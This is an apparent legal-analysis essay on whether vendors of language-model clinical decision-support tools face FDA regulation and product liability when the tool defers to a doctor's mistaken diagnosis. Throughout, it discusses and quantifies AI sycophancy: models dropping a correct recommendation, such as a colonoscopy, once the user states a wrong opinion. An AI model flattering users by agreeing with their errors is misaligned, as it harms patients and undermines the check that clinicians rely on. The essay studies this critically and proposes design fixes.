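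Even so, a critic of the tool could use one of the guidance's examples, which describes software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Although the use is not urgent and the developer trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases, the FDA classes the software as a device, partly because the clinician cannot find out which key variables influenced the recommendation. In the running case, one key variable was the doctor's own opinion. The tool's explanation might list true facts about haemorrhoids without revealing that the tool recommends a colonoscopy when given the same findings without that opinion.

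The vendor can correctly answer that the doctor typed the opinion and so knew it was an input, but that doesn't tell the doctor how it affected the output. A doctor who reads a reasoned paragraph cannot tell whether the reasons produced the conclusion or the model added them afterwards. The FDA has not said how its mammogram example applies here, and the guidance mentions AI only in passing, as one of several methods a developer might use. Under the current text, the vendor probably has the stronger argument if its disclosures are otherwise thorough.

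### Why deference weakens the check

Even if the tool meets the independent review criterion, it may not get the protection that the criterion assumes. The argument has four steps:

1. The law lets this software onto the market without FDA review partly because a clinician will review its recommendations.
2. That review protects a patient only if the clinician sometimes rejects a wrong recommendation.
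3. Deference makes the tool wrong more often when the clinician is already wrong, and usually in the same way.
4. The clinician is therefore unlikely to reject the particular errors that deference adds.

The statute suggests that Congress saw the clinician as a safeguard, though Congress may also have wanted to spare low-risk software the cost of regulation. The FDA can regulate otherwise exempt decision-support software as a device if it finds that using the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. It must publish a proposed order with its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment. It must also consider how far the software is meant to support a professional's judgement and whether the professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the advice.

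A hypothetical example illustrates the third step. A doctor makes 1,000 diagnoses, 100 of them wrong, and consults a tool that answers 90% of cases correctly on a neutral query. If the tool's errors were independent of the doctor's, it would give the right answer for about 90 of the 100 wrong diagnoses. With a flip rate of 20%, it would instead agree with the doctor in 18 of those 90 cases and correct only 72. The doctor's review will not catch the 18 errors, because the doctor already believes the wrong answer.

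The criterion may, however, work quite well for ordinary software errors. If the tool recommended a drug to which the patient was allergic, the doctor would have a fair chance of noticing, because the doctor would not already be inclined to believe the drug was safe.

In the statute, "independent" describes the clinician's review, and no condition requires the software's answer to be independent of the clinician. If a deferential tool gives every reason in plain language and the doctor reads them all, the review is as independent as the statute requires, even though the reviewer is the person whose mistake produced the answer. A defender of the criterion can point out that doctors who trained together also share blind spots, and nobody concludes that they cannot review each other's work. But a deferential tool differs from such a colleague because it can acquire a new error from its reviewer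 in a single message.

### Whether the doctor relied primarily on the tool

The family doctor had a diagnosis before opening the tool, so the vendor could also argue that the doctor was seeking confirmation and not relying primarily on the answer. On this argument, the doctor relied on their own judgement, as the guidance says clinicians should.

The reply is convincing for the diagnosis of haemorrhoids but less so for the decision to order nothing further. If the doctor was 70% sure and would have referred the patient if the tool had raised a doubt, the tool's answer determined whether the colonoscopy took place. The FDA's account of automation bias includes errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the software did not prompt them to.

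However, the tool's agreement can be decisive even when the doctor relied mainly on their own examination and experience. The vendor's reply therefore probably succeeds on the ordinary meaning of "primarily".

The vendor's marketing could change that. The criterion concerns the maker's intention, so how the maker expects clinicians in general to use the product matters more than one doctor's state of mind. A vendor that advertises a second opinion for unsure doctors encourages them to let the tool resolve their doubts, more than a vendor that offers a search of the medical literature does.

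If the reply succeeds, it succeeds for any clinician who states a view first, which is when this kind of deference arises. The criterion would then let through a tool that defers to the clinician's view, although it would exclude one that clinicians are meant to follow without thinking.

### Two examples from the guidance

In one of the 2026 examples, software takes a radiologist's written findings and drafts a summary for the patient's report, including a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines. The FDA will not enforce device rules against it as long as a professional reviews, revises and finalises the draft. If the software also analysed the image, it would remain a regulated device.

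A radiologist might write, "Two-centimetre lung nodule with spiky edges, probably an old infection." Spiky edges suggest cancer. Software that relied only on the description of the nodule would recommend further investigation, while software that deferred to the radiologist's opinion might draft a report of an old infection. The professional who then reviews the draft may be the same radiologist. If the radiologist had missed the spiky edges, the software would not have had that information. The cause would then be a factual error in the radiologist's note rather than the software's deference, but the result for the patient would be the same.

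If the software in this example analyzed the image, it would have information independent of the radiologist and so a basis for disagreeing, but it would also come under FDA regulation. A vendor that wants to avoid the cost of regulation therefore has a reason to build a version that relies entirely on the radiologist. The FDA has good reason to regulate image analysis strictly, because such software can make its own mistakes, but the rule does not account for the radiologist's errors that the software might catch.

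The other example is older and appears in both the 2022 and 2026 versions. It concerns order sets, which are ready-made groups of tests or treatments from which a clinician can choose. The FDA lists "evidence-based" order sets tailored to a condition, a disease or a "clinician preference" as functions that meet the third condition. A vendor could cite this as proof that the FDA regards adapting to the clinician as normal.

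It does prove that, within limits. One doctor may prefer to see blood tests at the top of the list, and another may prefer one of two equally good bowel preparations before a colonoscopy. These are preferences among acceptable options, whereas "I think this is haemorrhoids" is a belief about the patient and can be false. If software learned that a doctor rarely ordered colonoscopies and left the procedure out of the order set for bleeding with anaemia, the set would no longer be evidence-based. A fixed order set is also easier to inspect, because the hospital can read it before anyone uses it. A language model produces a new list each time, and the doctor may never learn what it would have shown a colleague with different habits.

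### Language-model products that the FDA has cleared

Vendors can also choose to go through device regulation. The usual route is 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. At least one product that uses a language model appears to have done this, an app called UpDoc that helps adults with type 2 diabetes follow an insulin plan. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), from a regulatory consultancy, gives the clearance date as 23 December 2025. UpDoc's maker announced the clearance six months later and described the product as using patient-facing large language models.

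According to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, the language model handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose from a plan that the patient's doctor has defined. A patient can't get a larger dose by insisting on one, though a false blood-sugar reading could still make the dose wrong. This separation is one way to limit the harm from deference, but it works only where a formula can give the answer, and no such formula exists for diagnosing the cause of bleeding.

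FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc, number K253281, never mentions a language model. It refers to a "Conversation Service" and compares the app with an earlier insulin product called d-Nav. The entry for clinical studies reads "Not applicable", though the company submitted studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely, along with software tests and a risk analysis. The summary does not report any test of whether the app agrees with a user who is mistaken.

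MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. This report and UpDoc's announcement may both be defensible, though they seem to conflict, because the FDA cleared a product whose regulated calculation is conventional and whose language model operates outside that calculation.

A second clearance is further from the running case. Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, reports on software that finds abnormalities in chest X-rays. It is built on a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. Neither product gives a doctor an opinion on a diagnosis the doctor has typed.

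The rules may change. In August 2026, the FDA issued a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, which had drawn hundreds of comments by November, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

### What device status does to a lawsuit

Federal law can block a claim under state law, an effect known as preemption. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 forbid states from imposing safety requirements on a device that differ from or add to the federal ones. A verdict under state law that a device needed a safer design can count as a state requirement, so preemption can block an injured patient's claim.

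The leading case is the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic*. A balloon catheter had burst inside Charles Riegel's coronary artery. The catheter had premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route, in which the agency examines the evidence that a high-risk device is safe and effective. After approval, the maker needs the agency's permission for changes that affect safety. The Court barred state claims over the catheter's design because they would add to these federal requirements. A patient can still sue if the maker broke a federal requirement and state law imposes a matching duty.

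In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had reached the opposite result for a device with 510(k) clearance, letting a design claim proceed. Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed because of a defective lead, the wire that connects it to the heart. The FDA had compared the pacemaker with older devices but had not required it to take any particular form, so a jury's finding that the design was unsafe would not contradict a federal decision. On the same reasoning, UpDoc's clearance would probably not block a claim that its design was defective.

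Federal law can bar some state claims over a cleared device if the FDA has set detailed rules for that type of device. In *Papike v. Tambrands* (1997), a federal appeals court rejected a claim that a tampon's warning was inadequate, because an FDA regulation specified what the warning had to say. If the FDA set a specific limit on how far clinical software may defer to its user, a vendor that met the limit could argue that a jury may not impose a stricter one.

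The preemption clause does not protect non-device CDS, because it applies to devices and the vendor's position is that its software is not one. The vendor might argue instead that Congress, by excluding this software from federal regulation, meant to free it from state law as well. *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) makes that argument difficult. The Coast Guard had decided not to require guards on boat propellers, and a manufacturer argued that this decision barred a state claim over an engine without one. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because deciding not to regulate something is different from forbidding states to regulate it.

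Software that the FDA leaves alone under enforcement discretion is in much the same position. It is still legally a device, so the clause could apply in principle. But the FDA has neither approved its design nor set specific requirements for it, so a state verdict would have little to conflict with.

A vendor may want to tell the jury about its regulatory status even where that status does not block the claim, but courts do not always allow this. In *Cisson v. C. R. Bard* (2016), a pelvic mesh case, a federal appeals court upheld a judge's decision to keep evidence of 510(k) clearance from the jury because clearance had little to do with whether the product was safe. Non-device status would be even weaker evidence, because the FDA has not examined the tool. It shows at most that the vendor designed the tool for a clinician to review, and in the running case the clinician made the mistake.

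Only premarket approval would clearly protect the vendor from a design claim, and a text-based tool for decisions that can wait a few days is an unlikely candidate for it. The 58-year-old can therefore bring the claim in state court, where the vendor may first argue that software is not a product.

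## Whether the software is a product in American law

In most states, a seller is strictly liable for injuries caused by a defective product, so the injured person does not have to prove that the seller was careless. Strict liability does not cover services, which courts judge under negligence law. Courts have also mostly refused to apply it to ideas and information, partly because the First Amendment protects speech. The vendor of the family doctor's tool would therefore want a court to treat the tool's answer as a service or as speech.

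Whether the software is a product matters less than one might expect, because the claim is about the tool's design. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the case for strict liability is strongest for manufacturing defects, such as a hairline crack in a bottle. Most courts judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits, which is close to asking whether the designer took reasonable care. A claimant can also win on negligence alone. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, although SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that the court would not extend product liability to social media.

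### Goods and services

The usual starting point is the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a 1998 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow it but do not have to. Section 19 defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, also count if people distribute and use them in a similar enough way, but services do not.

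Software that a clinic uses over the internet is hardly tangible, so the 58-year-old's lawyer would have to argue that it is similar to tangible goods. The vendor sells the same tool to many clinics, can test it before release and can spread the cost of injuries across its customers. Courts gave much the same reasons for imposing strict liability on the makers of mass-produced goods. But Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023), a law firm's review, reports that most American decisions up to then suggested that computerised information is not a product.

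The vendor could also argue that the tool is a service because clinics pay for it by subscription, but this argument is fairly weak. Sharkey traces the exemption for services to courts' reluctance to hold professionals such as physicians and architects strictly liable for their judgement. She quotes a California court's description of a service as "no more than direct human action or human performance". Nobody at the vendor exercised judgement about the 58-year-old's anaemia. The argument that the tool's answer is speech is more serious.

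### The chart and the mushroom guide

Two older decisions by the same federal appeals court show that information may or may not count as a product. *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) concerned an airliner that crashed while approaching Las Vegas. The pilots' chart showed the approach from above and from the side, in two drawings of the same size but very different scales. Every number on the chart was correct, but the drawings were misleading, and the court upheld the finding that the chart was a defective product.

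In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. The court refused to apply product liability to the ideas in a book. It compared an aeronautical chart to a compass, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. It added in passing that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be a product, like the chart.

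The tool's agreement with the family doctor looks more like the guide, because it is prose that helps a reader identify something and the reader is free to disagree. The independent review criterion supports the comparison, since doctors can also review the reasoning in a textbook.

But a textbook's author chose its words, and they are the same for every reader. The tool, like an instrument, takes in one patient's findings and returns a result. In the running case, the result changed because of something other than a finding. A compass with this fault would point wherever its owner believed north was, and few people would call that the expression of an idea.

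The comparison with a compass is limited because anyone can check which way is north, whereas competent doctors can disagree about a diagnosis. The comparison is most convincing where the tool answered the neutral query correctly, because the claimant can then use that answer as the reference point. The chart therefore seems the better analogy for deference, although a court that looked mainly at the form of the answer could reasonably choose the guide.

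### *Garcia* and the line between an app and its ideas

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied a similar distinction to a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to fictional characters on the app Character.AI. The company argued that the app was a service and that its output was protected speech.

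The court held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app and not from "ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia had complained about the app's design, including the lack of age checks or a way to report problems, and the characters' human mannerisms. She had also complained about its content, including sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. The court reasoned that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of the alleged design defects.

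On this approach, much depends on how the 58-year-old's lawyer words the claim. Saying that the tool wrongly attributed the symptoms to haemorrhoids is a complaint about content, whereas saying that it drops a correct recommendation when its user states a wrong opinion is a complaint about design, for which the neutral query provides evidence.

The vendor would argue that deference, unlike a missing age check, appears only in the tool's words. Some of the mannerisms in *Garcia*, such as a character's "Uhm", also appear only in the chatbot's words, and the court still listed them among the design complaints. Another judge could treat deference differently, though, because it changes the medical content of an answer and not just its style.

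The ruling is also preliminary. The company had asked the court to dismiss the case, and at that stage a court assumes the claimant's allegations are true. On free speech, the court said only that it was not yet prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. But it accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. The vendor of a clinical tool could make the same argument on behalf of doctors, and might better explain why a reasoned medical answer communicates ideas.

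The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins of this kind might give claimants false hope. The settlement leaves unresolved whether that warning was right. It also means the ruling is one trial judge's view of Florida law, which other courts may find persuasive but need not follow.

### The suits against OpenAI

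Many of the later cases concern ChatGPT. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them in February 2026. The claimants allege, among other things, that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous because it reinforced users' delusional beliefs. This is similar to deferring to a clinician's mistakes, so a ruling on whether such behaviour counts as part of the product or as its speech would matter for clinical tools. The order in California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) addresses a procedural matter, a petition to handle the cases together.

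According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), a federal judge refused in April to pause a suit against OpenAI over the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg while a related state case went ahead. The suit includes a strict liability claim, but the judge was deciding whether both cases could proceed at once, not whether ChatGPT is a product.

The suit with facts most like the running case dates from July 2026. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a pastor who alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. The alleged harm in both cases is delayed treatment, but the pastor used ChatGPT himself, with no doctor in between, and he complains of inaccurate advice in general rather than of software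 agreeing with a user's mistake.

### How courts have treated clinical software

The most useful decision on clinical software, *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (Keenan, 2022), involves no AI. It is a federal appeals court decision about a hospital's system for entering medical orders. A surgeon had removed the gall bladder of Michael Taylor, a 25-year-old with sleep apnoea, and wanted the staff to monitor his blood oxygen continuously from that afternoon. She entered the order at 4:34 p.m. and chose "daily" and "once" from the menus.

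Without the surgeon's knowledge, "once" moved the start to 10:00 the next morning. The entry screen still showed 4:34 p.m. Cerner had built it to work this way, and the hospital could not change it. A second screen showed the correct time, but the order was the last of 30, and the surgeon could approve them all without scrolling down to it. At about 10:30 the next morning she found Taylor unresponsive, and he was left with brain damage.

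The trial judge ruled for Cerner without a trial, but the appeals court reversed by two votes to one because a jury could find that Cerner had designed the software negligently and failed to warn its users. Keenan treated the software as a product throughout. Judge Wilkinson dissented, mainly because he thought the hospital's staff had caused the injury, but he also applied product liability law.

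*Lowe* helps the 58-year-old because the dangerous feature was information on a screen, and the judges still analysed it as design. In both cases, the doctor also did not know how the software had handled what they typed. But the decision is weak authority because the court marked it as non-binding and neither judge discussed whether software is a product. The claims were also for negligence, since Virginia does not recognise strict product liability in tort. *Lowe* also concerned a start time, which is a simple fact, while the 58-year-old's case concerns an assessment, "this is probably haemorrhoids".

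Cases of this kind are rare. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from software, in medicine and elsewhere. They sorted the medical cases into three groups:

- Software for managing care or resources, such as Cerner's. (They describe that case as one about medication, but the order was for oxygen monitoring.)
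- Software that clinicians consult when making decisions about a patient.
- Software built into devices, such as infusion pumps and surgical robots.

Mello and Guha found that courts had been reluctant to apply product liability to software because it is not tangible. Claimants also struggled when they could show that the software had made an error but not which design flaw had caused it. A claim about deference may do better on the second point, because the claimant can identify a specific pattern, in which adding one sentence changes the answer, even if they can't explain what happens inside the model.

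The family doctor's tool belongs in the second group, as did the software in *Sampson v. HeartWise* (2023). A heart-screening program classified a young man with a family history of heart defects as "normal". His physicians followed it, and he died weeks later. Mello and Guha report that the claim against the physicians could go to trial, but that the court dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the developer's licence gave the physicians the final decision. Vendors of clinical tools can easily add such a term to their contracts, so a patient who has only a negligence claim may have no claim against the vendor. This defence is weaker against a strict liability claim, because strict liability does not depend on a contract the patient never agreed to.

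One non-medical decision in the review threatens the 58-year-old's claim more directly. The court rejected a design claim on the grounds that algorithms are not products and that liability might interfere with free speech. The review's description fits *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020). In that case, the mother of a murdered man sued the foundation behind a risk-scoring algorithm that New Jersey had used in deciding to release the suspect before trial. A federal appeals court applied section 19 and held that the algorithm was not a product, because the foundation did not distribute it commercially and because information, guidance and recommendations are not products.

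The first reason would not help a vendor that sells its tool to clinics, but the second would, because decision-support software provides recommendations. The claimant would have to reply that the complaint is about how the tool produces recommendations, not about the recommendations themselves. A court that accepted the distinction in *Garcia* would probably let the claim go ahead, while one that followed *Rodgers* would probably dismiss it.

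### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle much of this by statute. The *AI LEAD Act*, a Senate bill from Democrat Richard Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would make every AI system a "covered product" and let injured people sue its developer in federal court. The definition includes software that makes recommendations, so it would cover the family doctor's tool.

The bill also defines "design" broadly enough to include deference. The term covers the choice of training data, the training itself, testing, and any "unexpected skills or behaviors" in the system. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that nobody intended the tool to agree with mistakes. Claimants would usually still have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. Contract terms that unreasonably limit the developer's liability would be unenforceable, which might weaken the licence defence that worked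 in *Sampson*.

The sponsors included a finding that the bill creates product liability rules "without implicating expressive speech". But the courts decide what the First Amendment protects, so a vendor could still raise the argument that the court left open in *Garcia*.

Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the bill as "Introduced" on 3 August 2026. A rival bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, which would grant some AI developers conditional immunity, had the same status. Both bills will lapse unless they become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027. A newer proposal, the CLAIM Act from Representative Lori Trahan, would ease the way for lawsuits that third parties bring against the developers of AI (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). The 58-year-old is a third party in the ordinary sense of the term because they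 never used the tool.

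## Whether agreeing with the user can be a design defect

If a court accepts that the family doctor's tool is a product, the 58-year-old must next prove that its design was defective. States mainly use two tests, one based on what consumers expect and one that weighs risks against benefits. The Restatement adds a third test, very lenient toward vendors, for prescription drugs and medical devices.

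### Three tests for a design

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or foreseeable way. The test works best for products that jurors know from daily life. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court rejected the test for a claim about how a car's wheel and floor gave way in a crash, because ordinary drivers do not know how safe such parts can be. The court said experts may testify about what users expect if only a specialised group uses the product.

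The 58-year-old never saw the tool, so a court would probably ask what doctors expect of it. A doctor who asks for a second opinion presumably expects one that does not depend on the first. The trainee general practitioners interviewed in Germany asked language models to verify or challenge their diagnoses, which would be pointless if they expected automatic agreement. But if every doctor came to know that these tools tend to agree with their users, a tool that did so would be as safe as doctors expected and would pass the test, so the test is a weak basis for this claim.

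The risk-utility test compares a design's dangers with its benefits. The Restatement's version, section 2(b), requires the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and that omitting it made the product "not reasonably safe." The alternative must not create other dangers as large as those it removes. Some states require less of claimants. In *Potter v. Chicago Pneumatic Tool* (1997), Connecticut's Supreme Court declined to require an alternative design in every case. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant need only show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

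For the 58-year-old, the comparison is between the tool as sold and the same tool changed so that the doctor's opinion does not displace the colonoscopy. Everett and colleagues found that physicians did better with a model than without one, but the vendor cannot win just by proving that the tool helps doctors on average. A carmaker likewise cannot defend a dangerously placed fuel tank just by showing that the car is better than no car.

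Under section 6(c) of the Restatement, the design of a prescription drug or medical device is defective only if reasonable health-care providers who knew its risks and benefits would not prescribe it "for any class of patients". A drug that harms most people but helps one identifiable group passes this test, on the theory that doctors will give it only to that group. The tool would almost certainly pass too, because a well-informed doctor could still find it useful for some patients.

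The section probably does not apply, since it covers products that people can lawfully obtain only on prescription, and non-device CDS does not require one. The maker of a device that the FDA had restricted to use on a clinician's order would have a better argument that it applies. Even then, the reasoning behind the rule fits deference badly, because it depends on doctors keeping a risky product away from the patients it would hurt. The patients whom deference hurts are those whose doctors are mistaken and do not know it. Some courts have also rejected the rule entirely, as Nebraska's Supreme Court did in *Freeman v. Hoffman-La Roche* (2000).

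### The argument for a defect

The claimant's best case therefore rests on risk and utility. It has four premises:

1. The vendor sells the tool as a check on the doctor's judgement.
2. The tool's answer moves with the doctor's opinion when the evidence stays the same.
3. The vendor could foresee this.
4. A safer design was feasible.

If all four hold, the vendor left out a feasible change that would have made a safety check work better, and the design would be defective under section 2(b) provided the change did not cost too much. The vendor has an objection to each of the four.

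**Most agreement is correct.** Suppose doctors enter 10,000 diagnoses into the tool and 9,000 are right. A program that always printed "I agree" would be right in 90% of cases, far more often than the best model in the dental radiology study was on neutral queries. It would also be worthless, because doctors would learn nothing from it. A check is useful only if it responds differently in the 1,000 cases where the doctor is wrong, so the vendor cannot defend it by citing its accuracy over all 10,000.

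This reply depends on what the vendor promised. If it sold the tool for drafting letters or finding articles, agreeing with a wrong diagnosis is not a failure at that job, and the claim is much weaker. The claim doesn't disappear, because the law also covers foreseeable uses, and a vendor that gives doctors an open text box can foresee that some will ask the tool whether it agrees with a diagnosis.

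**The doctor asked a leading question.** The vendor may say the doctor got the answer the question invited. But a manufacturer has to design for how people actually use its product, and doctors often present a case by saying what they think it is. The tool could also have answered "no" to "Do you agree?" The objection would be stronger if the doctor had written "assume this is haemorrhoids and suggest a treatment", because the tool would then have been following an instruction.

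Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree*, a 2026 post about chatbots and legal advice, says that relevant facts and objectives should affect the answer but the conclusion the user wants never should. It calls sycophancy a defect for this reason. That rule seems too strict for medicine, because a doctor's opinion, unlike a litigant's hope of winning, is some evidence of the right answer. A narrower rule, that a bare opinion should not remove a recommendation the findings support, would be enough for the case of the 58-year-old.

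A tool's design can be defective even if nobody could have foreseen a particular answer. The vendor may argue otherwise, since a language model can respond differently to the same message. But brakes that fail on one journey in 100 are defective, even though the manufacturer cannot foresee which journey it will be. The tool's design determines how often it agrees with users' mistakes, and the vendor can measure that rate.

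Variation between runs does affect the proof. Suppose an expert enters the 58-year-old's case 20 times with the doctor's opinion and 20 times without it. If the tool recommends a colonoscopy in 19 runs without the opinion and 6 with it, the opinion clearly changes the answer. If the counts are 12 and 10, the difference could easily be chance, and the claimant has shown only that the tool is unreliable.

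Courts are unlikely to treat a single wrong answer as a manufacturing defect, though a claimant might argue for this to avoid having to show an alternative design. The Restatement defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the intended design. No vendor intends its tool to give wrong answers, so the claimant's argument would make every wrong answer a defect, however carefully the vendor had built the tool.

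A vendor could have known about deference, which Sharma and colleagues described in 2023 and which led OpenAI to withdraw an update in 2025. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says AI companies can no longer win by arguing that they could not have known, but this is a commentator's prediction about harm to consumers' mental health. A clinical vendor could still say it did not know how its own product behaved, though testing for deference is fairly cheap. Entering 500 cases 20 times each with the user's opinion and 20 times without it would take 20,000 queries, which would cost $1,000 at a hypothetical price of five cents each. Paying doctors to write and check the cases would cost more.

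**A tool that disagrees by default is also defective.** Vendors hold this view, and Stanford Law School's post likewise describes such disagreement as just as much of a defect as automatic agreement. In the experiment by Lopez and colleagues, GPT-5 with reasoning resisted most wrong diagnoses but also rejected most of the correct ones. The claimant therefore can't simply propose a tool that disagrees more. The alternative has to keep its answer when a doctor offers only an opinion, but still respond to a new finding. Even a tool like that will sometimes challenge doctors who are right, so the claimant has to show that the benefit of catching mistakes justifies those challenges.

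### Weighing 10,000 consultations

The numbers in this example are invented. In the same 10,000 consultations, 1,000 of the doctors' opinions are wrong. The tool catches 700 of these on a neutral query, but only 300 when the query includes the doctor's opinion. It also challenges some of the 9,000 correct opinions, 900 on a neutral query and 180 when the query includes the opinion. Doctors heed half of the tool's challenges, whether their opinion was right or wrong.

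| Per 10,000 consultations | Tool hears the opinion | Tool answers a neutral query | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong opinions challenged | 300 | 700 | +400 |
| Wrong opinions corrected | 150 | 350 | +200 |
| Wrong opinions left standing | 850 | 650 | −200 |
| Correct opinions challenged | 180 | 900 | +720 |
| Correct opinions abandoned | 90 | 450 | +360 |

The safer design prevents 200 errors and causes 360 new ones. It is still better if the average error it prevents does more than 1.8 times (360 divided by 200) as much harm as the average error it causes.

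For bleeding with anaemia, that condition is easy to meet. Wrongly abandoning a diagnosis of haemorrhoids leads to a colonoscopy that finds nothing, while wrongly keeping it may let a cancer grow for another year. Suppose one in 20 of the uncorrected errors and one in 1,000 of the unnecessary colonoscopies lead to serious harm. The safer design then prevents ten serious injuries and causes about 0.4. If the unnecessary colonoscopies cost $2,000 each, the total is $720,000, or roughly $75,000 for each serious injury avoided. Most juries would probably think that worth paying.

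The answer changes if uncorrected errors rarely do serious harm. If only one in 1,000 did, the safer design would prevent 0.2 serious injuries and cause 0.4. A jury might therefore find the same behaviour defective in a tool for cancer referrals but acceptable in one for mild rashes.

The calculation also depends on whether doctors continue to heed the tool's challenges. In the table, 300 of the deferential tool's 480 challenges are justified, or 63%. The safer tool makes 1,600 challenges, and only 44% are justified. Doctors who see more false alarms may pay less attention to all of them. The safer tool corrects more errors than the deferential one only if doctors heed at least 22% of its challenges. Clinicians override or ignore about 90% of conventional alerts. If they did the same with the safer tool, it would correct 70 wrong opinions, while the deferential one corrected 150. That comparison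 is probably too pessimistic, because an alert interrupts a doctor who did not ask for it, whereas the family doctor wanted an answer, but a vendor's expert would certainly raise it.

Two of the invented numbers favour the claimant. The first is the loss of 400 of 700 correct warnings, which means a flip rate of at least 57%, slightly above the highest rate in the dental radiology study. At a flip rate of 25%, including the doctor's opinion in the query would leave about 88 more errors uncorrected, rather than 200 more. The second is the assumption that a neutral query wrongly challenges only a tenth of correct opinions. A model that is right on 65% of neutral cases, like the best one in that study, might challenge far more.

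The table also shows how much weight the vendor's point about correct agreement deserves. Before consulting the tool, a doctor has a 90% chance of being right. That chance rises to about 93% when the deferential tool agrees and to about 96% when the safer one does. Both tools are usually correct when they agree with the doctor, but the deferential tool's agreement reduces the chance that the doctor is wrong by little more than a quarter.

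### Designs that would reduce deference

The claimant does not have to build an alternative design, but an expert must be able to describe one that would work. The obvious one is a tool that answers before the doctor gives an opinion, which a vendor could build in more than one way.

The simplest fix is to change the form so that the doctor enters the findings and reads the tool's answer before typing an opinion. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, this order kept the model's diagnoses almost entirely separate from the doctor's. Its weakness is automation bias, because a doctor who would have been right may follow a wrong answer that appears first.

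Alternatively, the doctor could type as before, while the software sends the model a second, neutral query in the background with the doctor's opinion removed. If the two answers differ, the screen shows both. The family doctor would have seen that the tool suggested haemorrhoids with the opinion and a colonoscopy without it. This takes about one extra query per consultation, or about $500 for all 10,000 consultations at five cents per query.

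The removal step is the difficult part because a single phrase can contain both a finding and a guess, as in "Piles visible on examination, probably the source." Software that deleted the finding would make the answer worse. A tool connected to the patient's record would also have to deal with every old opinion in the notes. None of the studies cited here measured how reliably software can separate findings from guesses in real clinical text, so a vendor could fairly dispute whether this version was feasible when it sold the tool.

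Other changes are available to a vendor that wants to leave the order of the consultation alone.

| Change | What is known of its effect | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Add a statement that the doctor is unsure | Restored the accuracy that GPT-5 had lost to misleading lists | Almost free, but GPT-5 still repeated many of the most dangerous suggestions |
| Run each query many times and keep only majority recommendations | Removed most of the potentially fatal suggestions | Twenty runs cost 20 times as much, and about a fifth of the helpful suggestions disappeared |
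| State the user's expertise in the vendor's instructions and not in the user's message | Greatly reduced deference in GPT-5.2 on exam questions | Almost free, but doctors can still mention their expertise |
| Choose or train a less deferential model | Large differences between models on the same cases | The model may resist correct opinions too, and a vendor may not control the training |

The cheap changes are probably the most persuasive in court. A jury may hesitate to demand a new training method, but it can easily understand that the vendor could have added a sentence to every query. However, researchers tested these changes on general-purpose models with published cases, so the claimant's expert would have to repeat the tests on the vendor's product.

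In *Defensive AI*, Gringras makes a related argument about chatbots that withhold medical information from the public. Gringras reports a study in which six leading models gave a fuller clinical picture to users who identified themselves as physicians than to laypeople with the same symptoms. On this argument, the product already includes the alternative design, and the company only has to extend it to everyone.

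The argument applies well to deference, with one gap. The tool's answer to the neutral query proves that it could recommend a colonoscopy for this patient, but not that a version that always answered neutrally would be safer overall, which depends on the false challenges. Gringras also points out that chatbots leave exact transcripts, so a court can put the same question to the same model again with one detail changed. This is an advantage over a dispute about what a doctor said in a consulting room, but it lasts only while the model is available. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, the model in many of the suits against the company. If the vendor of the family doctor's tool had changed models during the 14 months before the diagnosis, a new test would provide little evidence about the old tool.

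National Law Review describes a more basic doubt about whether design-defect law can handle language models at all, since nobody can trace a particular answer to a particular piece of programming. This matters less for deference, because an engineer can show that a tool defers too readily without tracing the cause, just as an engineer can show that a car rolls over too easily without identifying one faulty part.

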